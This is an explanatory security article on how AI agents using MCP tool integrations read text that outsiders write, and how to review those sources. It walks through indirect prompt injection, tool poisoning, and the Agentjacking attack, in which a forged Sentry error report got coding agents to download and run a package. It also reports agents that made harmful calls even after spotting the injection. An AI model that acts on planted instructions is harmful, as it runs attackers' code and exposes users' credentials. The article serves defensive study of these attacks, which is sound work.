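# Security review of data sources that AI agents read through tool integrations

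## AI agents, tool integrations and planted instructions

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step until it finishes the task. Tool integrations connect an agent to outside services, letting it read error logs, issue trackers, chat messages and database rows, which include some text written by strangers. A security review of data sources establishes which of them outsiders can write to and what their text could lead an agent to do. This matters because many agents can send email or run commands, and a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that someone else planted in the material.

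Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard. When the MCP project released the current version in July, it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Honeycomb, which stores performance data from running software, reported at the same time that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

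### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a company's customers send in support tickets through a web form. A support manager asks an assistant to summarise yesterday's open tickets. The assistant can search tickets and do nothing else.

MCP divides the work among a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the manager uses. It runs the model, holds the conversation and decides which calls go through. The server is the program that offers the tools, in this case a small one that handles access to the ticketing service. The client is a connector inside the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that each client connects to exactly one server, so a host with five integrations runs five clients.

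1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. For each tool the server returns a name, a schema for the inputs and a tool description, which explains in ordinary language what the tool does. The host puts these in front of the model.
2. The manager types the request. The host adds it to the standing instructions that the assistant's developer wrote, and sends everything to the model.
3. The model picks the ticket search and writes out a call: the tool's name, with "open" and yesterday's date as arguments.
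4. The host checks the call and may ask the manager to confirm it. The client then sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message.
5. The server turns the call into a query to the ticketing service and receives the matching tickets.
6. The server wraps the text of the tickets in a tool result and returns it. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model either writes the summary or calls another tool.

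The model never contacts the ticketing service directly. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the host mediates every interaction, so the host can apply a policy that stops a call. Whoever builds the host decides whether it does. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these messages, recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call. Model Context Protocol's general overview states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, so a host that allows every call can still exchange valid MCP messages.

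A tool result holds one or more items of content, usually text, and an error flag. The server can attach notes on the content's intended audience, priority and date of last change, but these notes have no standard field for the author. The server may also declare a schema for its output. The client can then check that a ticket's number is an integer and its body is a string, but a body containing planted instructions would still pass this check.

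Longer jobs repeat steps 3 to 6. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, write the loop as a growing history of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. If H_t is the history at step t, and o is the text that a tool has just returned, then

H_{t+1} = H_t · (tool, o)

where the dot means that the new message joins the end. The model chooses each later action from the accumulated history, so a ticket that it read at the second step can still affect what it does at the tenth. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the basic loop appends o without any safety check. The MCP specification does require servers to sanitise their outputs, and it advises clients to validate results before the model receives them. It offers no test, however, for telling a dangerous ticket from a merely rude one.

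MCP also keeps servers apart from one another. A server receives only the information it needs, and it cannot read the whole conversation or look into other servers. That protects the manager's conversation from a compromised server. It also means that the ticket server has no way to find out whether the same agent holds a tool that runs shell commands. Only the host has a view of the whole session, meaning one run of an agent with all the tools available to it and everything it has read. (MCP used to have sessions of its own, at the level of the connection, but the July 2026 version dropped them.)

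### Why the model cannot keep the ticket apart from the request

Until the result reaches the host, software can tell exactly where a ticket begins and ends. MCP messages use JSON, a structured data format, so a parser reads the body of the ticket as the value of one field, whatever the customer typed there. The model, however, receives the whole context as one long sequence of tokens (short fragments of text) and predicts the next one. For the ticket summary, that sequence contains text from at least four authors.

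| Text in the context | Who wrote it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The assistant's developer | General behaviour |
| Tool description | The publisher of the ticket server | Showing the model what it can call |
| Request | The support manager | The task |
| Tool result | Customers | Material for the summary |

Markers in the model's input show where each role's text starts and stops, and developers often add separators around outside material. In training, the model learned to treat text after a tool marker as information and text after a user marker as a request. It mostly does so, but the markers are also just input and cannot force it to. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that all the text is joined into one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from.

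Model developers have tried to train models to respect the markers more reliably. Wallace and colleagues formalised the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks sources by priority, so that when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranking source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) bases an instruction's privilege on how much the system's designer trusts its source, and describes a prompt injection as a tool response that overrides the user. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists several methods for teaching models this order, including special embeddings for different segments of the input and training models to ignore instructions inside data. These methods make models more likely to follow the hierarchy, but they do not strictly separate instructions from data as a parser would.

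Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well role markers work by examining models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each marker and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the marker's effect. They then applied the probe to text that sounded like a user but sat behind a tool marker. In three of the models, the probe gave a 79 to 88% probability that this was user text, so style had largely overridden the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least role confusion and 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but it fits the first finding, and it suggests that a ticket phrased like a manager's request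 is more dangerous than one that reads like a ticket.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in a tool result would break a lot of useful work, because people often want an agent to act on what it finds. For example, they may want it to follow a project's configuration file, or to choose its next step based on whether a record shows an error. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these context-dependent tasks and tests eight defences on a benchmark built around them. None of the eight was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Many defences had looked effective on earlier benchmarks because they suppressed the outside text, which hardly reduces an agent's usefulness when the user's prompt already spells out the whole task.

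### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a customer adds a paragraph to a ticket asking any AI system that may read it to put this ticket at the top of the summary. If the assistant complies, the manager gets a list that the customer has rearranged. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the agent will read instead of in the user's request. The customer needed only a web form to do this, not access to the host or the server.

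*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, soon after chatbots began to search the web. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on code-completion engines in which the attacker never interacted with the model directly. They distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text on a page for a system to retrieve, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends the text, for example by email. A support ticket would also count as active delivery. They also argued that, for a model with retrieval, processing untrusted text is analogous to executing arbitrary code. The analogy is now close to literally true for agents with shell access. In one case, a fake error report in the monitoring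 service Sentry led an agent to run a command on a developer's machine.

Planted instructions can reach an agent even when the server is neither faulty nor malicious. In guidance covered by Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Google's Chrome team warns that a trusted tool can return contaminated output to a browser agent whenever that output includes comments, reviews or forum posts from third parties. The NSA also advises against implicitly trusting tool outputs, even from components that an organisation has already vetted.

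Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If the ticket server built its queries by pasting a customer's name into a line of SQL, a customer could enter a fragment of SQL as a name and change what the query does, for example to return everybody's tickets. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program gives the database a statement with a blank where the name belongs and supplies the name separately, so the database treats whatever the customer typed as a value, not as an instruction.

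Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a good fix can restore the separation between them. A language model only predicts the next token and has no counterpart to the statement with a blank in it, so David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete cure. A parameterised query can safely fetch the customer's ticket unchanged at step 5, but at step 6 the same text enters the model's context, where it can work as an instruction.

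David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so designers should focus on fixed controls outside the model that limit what the system can do, rather than rely on keeping bad text out.

### What a review asks

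That advice shifts the focus to facts an organisation can establish without predicting what a model will do. In a review of data sources, those facts are which sources the agent reads, who can write to them, and what the agent can do after reading.

An agent usually reads more kinds of content than it has tools. One ticket search may return the customer's message, the customer's chosen display name, staff replies and attached files. MCP results can include text, images, audio and links to further documents. The model may also read error messages, because the MCP specification advises clients to pass it a failed tool's error text so that it can correct itself.

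Anyone who can open the web form can put text in a ticket, so the ticket system is an externally writable source, meaning one where people outside the organisation can place text. Tickets also contain staff replies. To treat these differently from text submitted through the form, a review needs a way to rank content, such as integrity levels.

Reviewing the data a tool returns is different from vetting the tool itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study by OX Security, which analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The firm advised security teams to ask who controls a tool, whether they can verify the code it runs, and whether they will know when that code changes. These are sensible questions, since OX could find a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers. But a ticket server could pass all three checks and still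 deliver instructions planted in a customer's ticket word for word, because it is designed to deliver tickets.

The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent can do after reading it. With the ticket search alone, the worst outcome is a misleading summary. If the agent also has a tool that sends email, the same text could cause it to send other customers' details to a stranger. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, whose team found planted instructions on live web pages, describes an AI that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send emails, execute terminal commands or process payments as a high-impact target. In March, the MCP maintainers wrote that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends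 on the agent's other tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

David C repeats a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read a customer's ticket should not be able to run commands on the company's machines, because the customer cannot.

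## Who delivered the content and who wrote it

When the support assistant fetches a ticket, it reads text that a customer wrote and a server delivered. The organisation probably knows a lot about the server but almost nothing about the customer. Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of content, who changed it and what delivered it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for provenance records, *PROV-DM* (2013). It defines provenance as a record of everyone and everything involved in "producing, influencing, or delivering" a piece of data. Those may be three different parties. The model also lets several people share responsibility for one document in different roles, such as author and editor. So there can be more than one correct answer to who a text comes from.

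### Four questions in one

Security teams often ask whether an integration is trusted. That question combines four others, and answering one well does little to answer the rest. The Postmark and Asana incidents in the table come from *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025).

| Question | Where to look for an answer | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the server's code what it claims to be? | The publisher's identity, a code review | An unofficial server for the email service Postmark secretly copied all outgoing mail to attackers |
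| Does the server deliver faithfully? | Tests and monitoring | A bug in the MCP server of Asana, a project management service, exposed data across customers |
| Who wrote the content? | Author fields, write permissions | A stranger fills in the support form |
| Who changed it on the way? | Edit histories, records of copying | A bot copies half of a message and drops the sender's name |

Errico and colleagues distinguish supply-chain attackers, who publish or take over a server, from content-injection attackers, who can only place text in a legitimate service. Unlike content-injection attackers, supply-chain attackers may be able to run their own code on the user's machine.

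Even the question about code is hard to answer. When Errico and colleagues wrote, the chat service Slack had no official MCP server, but the Python package index had two unofficial ones with plausible names. Publishers in the MCP registry had to prove only that they owned a code repository or a web domain. The NSA also warns that a server can often change its capabilities or data access after approval without needing new approval, so an answer that was good at the time of review may no longer hold.

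The NSA also recommends signing MCP messages cryptographically. A signature lets the host detect whether someone altered a ticket after the server signed it. But the server signs whatever the ticketing service gave it, so a ticket with planted instructions would still have a valid signature.

### Several authors in one result

A single tool result can contain text and data from several parties. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*, the reference for programs that fetch bug reports and requests from the code-hosting site, includes a sample issue with several dozen fields. On a public project, where anyone with an account can file an issue, the main fields come from the following parties.

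| Part of the issue | Who determines it | Can a stranger choose the words? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and creation date | GitHub | No |
| Author's association with the project | GitHub, from the account's role | No |
| Author's username | The account holder | Yes, within a short name |
| Title and body | The person who filed the issue | Yes |
| Labels and milestone | Usually the project's maintainers | Usually not |

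A program that reads GitHub's response field by field can separate the issue's number and date from its text, but the model receives them all as one run of text. The number and date are genuine and make the issue look official, but they prove only that GitHub received this text at that time.

The association field is more useful because it shows the author's relationship to the project, such as collaborator. Rankings such as GitHub's integrity levels can build on it. The response gives the time of the last update but doesn't name the editor, so if a maintainer rewrites half of a stranger's report, the stranger still appears as its only author. The same address returns pull requests (proposed changes to the code) along with ordinary issues, so a tool that lists issues may return more kinds of outside text than a reviewer would expect from its name.

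### Where "we vetted the service" goes wrong

Many organisations reason that they have vetted a service, so they can rely on what it returns. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. We vetted the service and found it sound.
2. A sound service returns the content it stores without altering it.
3. The content it stores comes from people we have reason to rely on.

Vetting a ticketing or monitoring service doesn't make the content it returns reliable, because these services exist to collect text from outsiders. For an established service, the vetting may well have been thorough, and the service probably does return what it stores. But people rarely state the assumption that the service itself supplies the content, so they rarely check it. More vetting of the service wouldn't solve this problem, since the fake error report in Sentry reached the agent through a genuine service.

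Vetting the service helps show that a ticket is an accurate copy of what the customer wrote. The support manager, or an agent, still needs other grounds for relying on the ticket as a description of the facts, let alone as a guide to what to do next.

The whole argument holds for some sources, such as a price table that only the finance team can edit, but these are less common than they seem. A company's build log looks internal because the company's build system writes it, but it may include the title of an outsider's pull request.

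Most of the software that connects agents to services takes the same shortcut. In March, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no finer distinction. A server's author can set a flag, `openWorldHint`, to indicate whether a tool deals with outside parties, and the protocol assumes it does unless the author says otherwise. But the maintainers acknowledge that "external" might mean outside the company's network or merely outside the local machine. If it means outside the network, an author could mark a ticket database in the company's own data centre as closed, even though customers write to it.

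A flag on a tool also can't show that an issue's number and body have different authors. The maintainers' interest group on these annotations plans to discuss whether they should apply to individual responses too. GitHub and OpenAI staff co-wrote a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, but it was not among the accepted or final proposals on the Model Context Protocol list in late November.

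### What server attestation establishes

Server attestation lets a host check, before using a server, that someone the organisation trusts has vouched for it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a version for MCP called mcp-attested, first proposed in May. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Connecting them in the obvious way would have given the model every tool they offered, possibly including one that deletes all of a user's mail.

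Under the proposal, the server publishes a short document at a fixed web address. The document names the server, its publisher, its version and its clearance level, which is a rank for how sensitive the data sent to it may be. A signer approves the document with a cryptographic signature. The host keeps a locked list of signers' keys, with the levels that each signer may vouch for, and it refuses the server at the first check that fails:

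1. The document describes an MCP server and carries a signature.
2. The signer's key is on the host's list and has not expired.
3. The signer may vouch for the stated clearance level.
4. The signature matches the document.
5. The server's level is high enough for the task, so that rank(server) ≥ rank(required).
6. If the document lists permitted web hosts, the server's host is among them.

Because the signature covers the clearance level, a server can't raise its own clearance. Even after the host admits a server, it can call only the tools that the operator has permitted for that server. The host refuses any other call before sending anything over the network. If a check fails, the strict version of the software blocks the connection, while the open version returns a warning and lets the host continue.

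Metere distinguishes attestation from two checks that MCP connections may already include. TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, confirms that the host reached the address it intended. OAuth, a standard for granting access to accounts, establishes whether the user may use the server. Attestation adds a check on whether the organisation has authorised the server to provide tools, and for what sensitivity of data.

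All 48 of Metere's automated tests pass. Metere also had a language model generate attacks, and the software refused all of the resulting 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 forged documents. A check for an exact name or a valid signature should refuse every such input, however many there are, so these totals are less impressive than they look. The smaller set of adversarial tests was more informative because it exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which did not tie a document to the host it was meant for.

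Attestation mainly helps with the question about the server's code, but it doesn't fully answer it. The signed fields include a version number but no fingerprint of the code, so the host can confirm that a trusted party vouched for the server but can't confirm that the server still runs the code that party examined. Metere states that the design doesn't stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, and relies on a separate monitor to handle later changes to those tools.

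It also doesn't inspect the content sent over the connection. The clearance level determines what data may be sent to the server, not who wrote the text that comes back. An attested ticket server with ticket search on its permitted list would pass every check and still return the planted ticket. The list of permitted tools would still limit the damage, for instance by blocking a call to delete a mailbox.

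Lack of adoption is another obstacle. Google's servers publish no such document, so Enclawed's own connection to Gmail skips the check and relies on a description of the server that Enclawed signed locally. In late November, none of MCP's accepted or final proposals included server attestation.

### When the server itself is hostile

In tool poisoning, a server's operator hides instructions in a tool description, which the host shows to the model before the agent fetches any tickets. An organisation can investigate the operator and refuse to use the server, but it can't refuse customers in the same way because it wants their tickets.

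A tool description should seldom change, so a host can store a hash of it (a short fingerprint computed from the text) and raise an alarm when the hash changes. That would catch an attack the NSA describes, in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation, switched to a hostile one after its second use, and got an agent to expose a user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, legitimate server. Hash checks can't identify hostile text in a ticket queue, because all the text there is supposed to be new.

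The largest test of tool poisoning across agent software appeared in November. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, protect the model from poisoned tool descriptions. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 frameworks and one direct connection to OpenAI's API, for a total of 9,720 combinations. In each run, the agent received a harmless task, a legitimate server with five working tools, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret.

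A run counted as vulnerable to an attack if the agent's tool calls contained the secret or the attacker's address, or if a server at that address received a request. This test is stricter than checking whether the model wrote a harmful call, because the framework had to dispatch the call.

The attack succeeded in 2,113 runs, or 22.9% of those that produced a verdict. In 255 of them, the secret verifiably reached the attacker's address, and in another 487 the agent contacted the address without sending the secret. The only evidence of success in the remaining 1,371 is the tool call. Most of these calls went to a tool on the hostile server that logged the call and sent nothing onward, so the lack of network traffic is due more to the test's design than to any resistance by the agent.

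The agent's model made the biggest difference, with attack success rates ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable in only ten runs, but in four of those its output identified the prompt injection and it still made the harmful call.

None of the frameworks inspected the descriptions, and nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The low outliers resulted from incidental design features. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, does not allow two tools with the same name, which happened to block the 14 scenarios that imitated a legitimate tool. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completes the outgoing call. The choice of framework can still matter for a given model, since rates across the nine similar set-ups differed by a median of 10.2 percentage points, and by 36.5 for Llama 4 Maverick.

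Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length in descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they included instructions to use a neighbouring tool instead. Such instructions are often good documentation, so this kind of attack is hard to filter by wording.

The pair filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all of them. Microsoft replied that the attacker would already have to control the server, and that its AutoGen framework documents MCP servers as trusted. This position is defensible for tool poisoning, since the user chose the server, but it offers no protection against a planted ticket, which an untrustworthy customer writes and a trustworthy server delivers.

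The 22.9% is a poor estimate of the risk from planted tickets because the attacker controlled a server in every scenario, and 26 of the 45 scenarios attacked through the tool description. All the scenarios were single exchanges based on published techniques, so similar attacks may have appeared in some models' training data.

### Copied, summarised and old text

Provenance is easy to establish for a ticket that one customer typed yesterday, but harder for text that has been moved or is now governed by different rules.

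Suppose a colleague pastes a stranger's message into the company chat, and an agent later reads the channel. The chat service records the colleague as the author. W3C treats this kind of copying as quotation. In its example, Luc copies a paragraph from Paul's blog, and the record attributes the copy to Luc and the blog to Paul, and links the two. By the same logic, the colleague is responsible for posting the message and the stranger for its wording.

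A colleague who posts a customer's message endorses it only if they deliberately decide to treat the text as more reliable. They may have pasted it to ask whether it was a scam. If they add "please do what this customer asks", the request does come from inside the company. But that request probably doesn't cover parts of the message they never read, which could include most of a long error log.

When a bot copies customer messages into a private tracker, no person judges what it copies. Any customer can place text in the tracker by writing to the form that the bot reads, so the tracker is an externally writable source. Its permissions can make it look closed to outsiders, because only the staff and the bot have accounts. A reviewer has to trace each automated account back to its inputs, and keep going if those inputs are copies too. The account type in GitHub's response may show that a bot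 filed an issue, but not whose words the bot copied.

A model's summary of an outside email is even harder to attribute, because the model may have chosen every word. W3C would call the summary a derivation, meaning something new built from something that already existed. W3C adds that using an input doesn't prove derivation, since a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Someone can check the canvas for the colour, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's summary which parts of the context influenced it. The cautious assumption is that all of them might have, so the summary counts as partly the outsider's work, even though a search for copied phrases won't find the connection.

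Storing the summary can make the problem worse. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an agent that saves an unchecked conclusion as a note. A later session retrieves the note as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp, although nobody has verified it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false note can cause an action without supporting it. The distinction matters here because a log showing that the agent consulted a company record may look like a justification even when the record only repeats an outsider's email. Rules for labelling such derived content therefore have to preserve the email's origin.

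The relevant permissions are those in force when someone wrote or last changed the text, which may differ from today's. Suppose a company opened a support channel to customers for two years and then restricted it to staff. The current permissions list only staff, but an agent that searches the channel's history can still find what customers wrote. A recent modification date doesn't rule out customer-written text, because a staff member may have changed only a message's label.

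In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in which an agent approves a supplier under a policy the company had replaced long before. The old version was in the same search index as the new one, and nothing marked it as out of date. The researchers also ran identical queries repeatedly over 1,060 documents, and a common type of search by similarity of meaning returned varying sets of documents for 80% of the queries. A reviewer who searches the support channel once and sees only staff messages therefore can't conclude that the agent will never retrieve a customer's message.

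Sulpovar and colleagues propose recording each document's author, date and content in a chain of hashes so that later tampering can be detected. This protects a record only once it is in the chain. If a staff member imported the old support channel under their own name, the chain would preserve the wrong attribution. Wang and colleagues distinguish more generally between how a provenance record was created and how well it is protected against changes. When nobody can determine who could have written an old record, reviewers should treat it as though an outsider wrote it.

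## How a fake error report became a command on a developer's machine

In June 2026, Tenet Security described an attack in which a stranger's error report led AI coding agents to run a program on developers' machines. The report passed through Sentry, a legitimate service whose own MCP server delivered it to the agents as stored. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls the attack Agentjacking and stresses that it requires no stolen password or break-in at the target.

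### A key that anyone can copy

Sentry describes its product as a monitoring platform that helps developers find and fix problems in their applications. A company adds Sentry's code to its website, and when something fails in a visitor's browser, that code sends Sentry a report called an event. It contains an error message, a list of the function calls that led to the failure, and other details. Developers then work through the resulting issues in a queue.

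The code in the browser gets the destination for its reports from the Data Source Name (DSN), a web address that combines a public key, Sentry's server and a project number. Every visitor's browser receives the DSN, so anyone can copy it from the page's source. Sentry's reference page, *Data Source Name (DSN)*, describes DSNs as safe to keep public because they allow people to submit events but not to read anything. Its help page, *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability*, says that a visible key is not a vulnerability and that someone with the key can't modify or delete data either.

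This reasoning covers the events already in the project, but not who sends new ones. Sentry acknowledges on the reference page that any user can send events "with any information they want", though it describes such abuse as rare. As long as only people read the queue, a false report would mostly waste a developer's time. Sentry lets customers block specific IP addresses or replace a DSN, but a website has to publish the replacement too, so an attacker can copy it.

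### From the error queue to the shell

The Hacker News, a security news site, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describe the same sequence:

1. The attacker copies the DSN from the target's website.
2. The attacker sends an invented event to Sentry. Sentry requires nothing beyond the DSN, so it accepts the event and files it with the genuine errors.
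3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent queries Sentry's MCP server, which returns the invented event.
4. Part of the event looks like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error, and recommends running a diagnostic command.
5. The agent runs the command on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions.

In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and ran it. According to *Agentjacking* (2026), an analysis published a few days after the disclosure, the package checked for cloud and code-repository credentials and reported to Tenet's server whether they existed. A hostile package could have sent the credentials themselves.

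The fourth step depends on the server returning the event as Markdown, which marks headings and code blocks with ordinary typed characters. The attacker can type those characters too, so a heading inside the error message looks just like one from Sentry's template. Tenet placed its text in the message and in the names of context fields, which hold extra details about an error. Whoever sends the event chooses those names, though a reader would normally expect the company's own developers to have chosen them.

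Sentry's MCP server can also return real advice. According to Sentry's documentation, an agent can use the server to call Seer, Sentry's AI debugging tool, so a recommended fix in a result from the server is not suspicious in itself.

The agent can run commands on the developer's machine through a separate shell tool, which it needs for ordinary work such as running tests. Sentry's server can't run commands there. It is reasonable to let a coding agent read errors and run tests, but the attack exploits the agent's ability to do both in one session.

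Tenet also used detailed system prompts to tell the agents to ignore untrusted data, but they still ran the command. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, argued in an interview with TechSpective (2026) that once an agent finds what looks like a real problem, it treats the fix as the conclusion of its own investigation, so it never applies the warning about outside data. This is a conjecture about what happens inside the model, though it is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a text can outweigh the marker around it.

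### What Tenet's figures count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with valid DSNs through which an outsider could inject events. *Agentjacking* describes the search as passive and adds that 71 of the organisations rank among the million most popular websites. An organisation is at risk of command execution only if it also has a developer who connects a coding agent to Sentry, which a search for public keys can't show. But every website that reports browser errors to Sentry has to publish a DSN, so the total probably reflects how widely Tenet searched more than how many organisations are exposed.

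The other two figures, "more than 100" and 85%, are harder to interpret. According to Tenet's own summary, more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled testing. Other accounts, including Hackread's *Agentjacking* and Callahan's *Agentjacking* (2026), use the figures to describe different things.

| Account | What "more than 100" counts | What the 85% success rate covers |
|---|---|---|
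| The Hacker News | Organisations that Tenet tested | Attacks on several widely used coding assistants |
| *Agentjacking* | Agent instances that Tenet tested | Attack attempts on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex |
| Hackread | Organisations whose agents ran the test program | Gives no rate |
| Callahan | Agents that acted on the errors | Attacks on Claude Code alone |

Even Callahan is inconsistent, since Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (2026) applies the 85% to tests across more than 100 organisations.

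These differences change what the figures mean. If Tenet tested 100 organisations and succeeded at 85%, it had 85 successes. If the 100 were the successes, the same rate would imply about 118 attempts. If the 85% came from separate tests on Claude Code, the two numbers can't be combined. The press accounts also don't give the number of organisations that received a fake event. If Tenet sent one to all 2,388, 100 successes would be a rate of about 4%, possibly because most of the fake events never reached an agent.

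The 85% is therefore best understood as a rough success rate once an agent has read the fake report, not as the chance that a report sent to a randomly chosen company leads to a command being run.

The evidence that the attack worked at real companies doesn't depend on these rates. Tenet confirmed that agents ran its program at organisations from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that one was a cloud-security vendor. "Controlled" seems to refer to what the program did, not to a laboratory setting. According to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*, Tenet said it marked its traffic as responsible disclosure and collected limited metadata without stealing secrets.

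### Who should fix it

Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It did add a service-wide filter that blocks one string from Tenet's test. *Agentjacking* reported in mid-June that Sentry had issued no statement of its own, so this account comes only from Tenet. VPNCentral reports that Sentry left mitigation to model developers, and that Sentry's MCP project describes the server as designed for coding agents with a human in the loop.

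Sentry has a reasonable case, because an error report can legitimately contain almost any text, including code and commands, and an attacker's browser holds the same key as a customer's. The filter stops someone who copies Tenet's test exactly, but an attacker can get past it by rewording the text. Still, the server could mark which parts of a result came from the sender of the event, and stop the sender's text from creating headings that look like Sentry's. The planted text would still reach the agent, but it would no longer look like official guidance.

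Tenet argues that the only place left to catch the attack is at the agent's runtime, when the agent is about to act. Tenet has a commercial interest in that conclusion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the launch of Tenet's product on 17 June, days after the research appeared, and a Tenet Security sales sheet describes Agentjacking through emails and customer records before presenting the company's solution. The argument still has merit because the host is the only component that handles both the error report and the pending command.

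Sternberg compares the situation with the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had settled who was responsible for what. Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, doesn't know enough about a customer's business to tell a legitimate new package from a malicious one. In practice, that leaves much of the decision to the organisation that connected Sentry to Claude Code, since it can find out which sources are public and which agents can run shell commands.

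According to Callahan, the attack also has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many scanners match installed software against that catalogue. An organisation could therefore pass such a scan with every component up to date and still have the combination of access that Tenet exploited.

### Permission to act, but for whom?

Tenet claims the attack gets past firewalls, identity controls and endpoint detection (software that watches computers for suspicious behaviour) because every action is authorised. It calls this the Authorized Intent Chain. The claim depends on what "authorised" means, a problem Norm Hardy described in the 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*.

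Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory to record usage statistics. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user supplied the name of the billing file, which was also in that directory. The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

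The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to the directory but didn't check whose authority it was using. The compiler had its own permission to write the statistics and was acting on the user's behalf when it wrote the debugging output, but it had no way to keep the two authorities separate.

Tenet's attack has the same structure. Sentry lets strangers submit events, and the developer lets the agent read Sentry and use the shell, but nobody has allowed a stranger to run programs on the developer's machine. Each step is authorised only if the check ignores where the command came from.

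Tenet is right, then, about controls that check only whether the agent has permission. Other products might still notice or stop the attack, because the command visibly downloads an unfamiliar package, looks for credentials and contacts an unfamiliar server. Tenet's test program was harmless, so its failure to set off an alarm is weak evidence about how security software would respond to a program that actually stole credentials.

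Some controls can also block the damage without recognising the attack. Tenet released agent-jackstop, a free set of configurations for Cursor and Claude Code. Its main control, as Callahan describes it, blocks all network destinations except those on a permitted list, which stops both the package download and the report to the attacker's server. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats limits on outgoing connections as mandatory for coding agents. A team that needs npm might have to permit the download, but it could still block the connection that sends credentials out.

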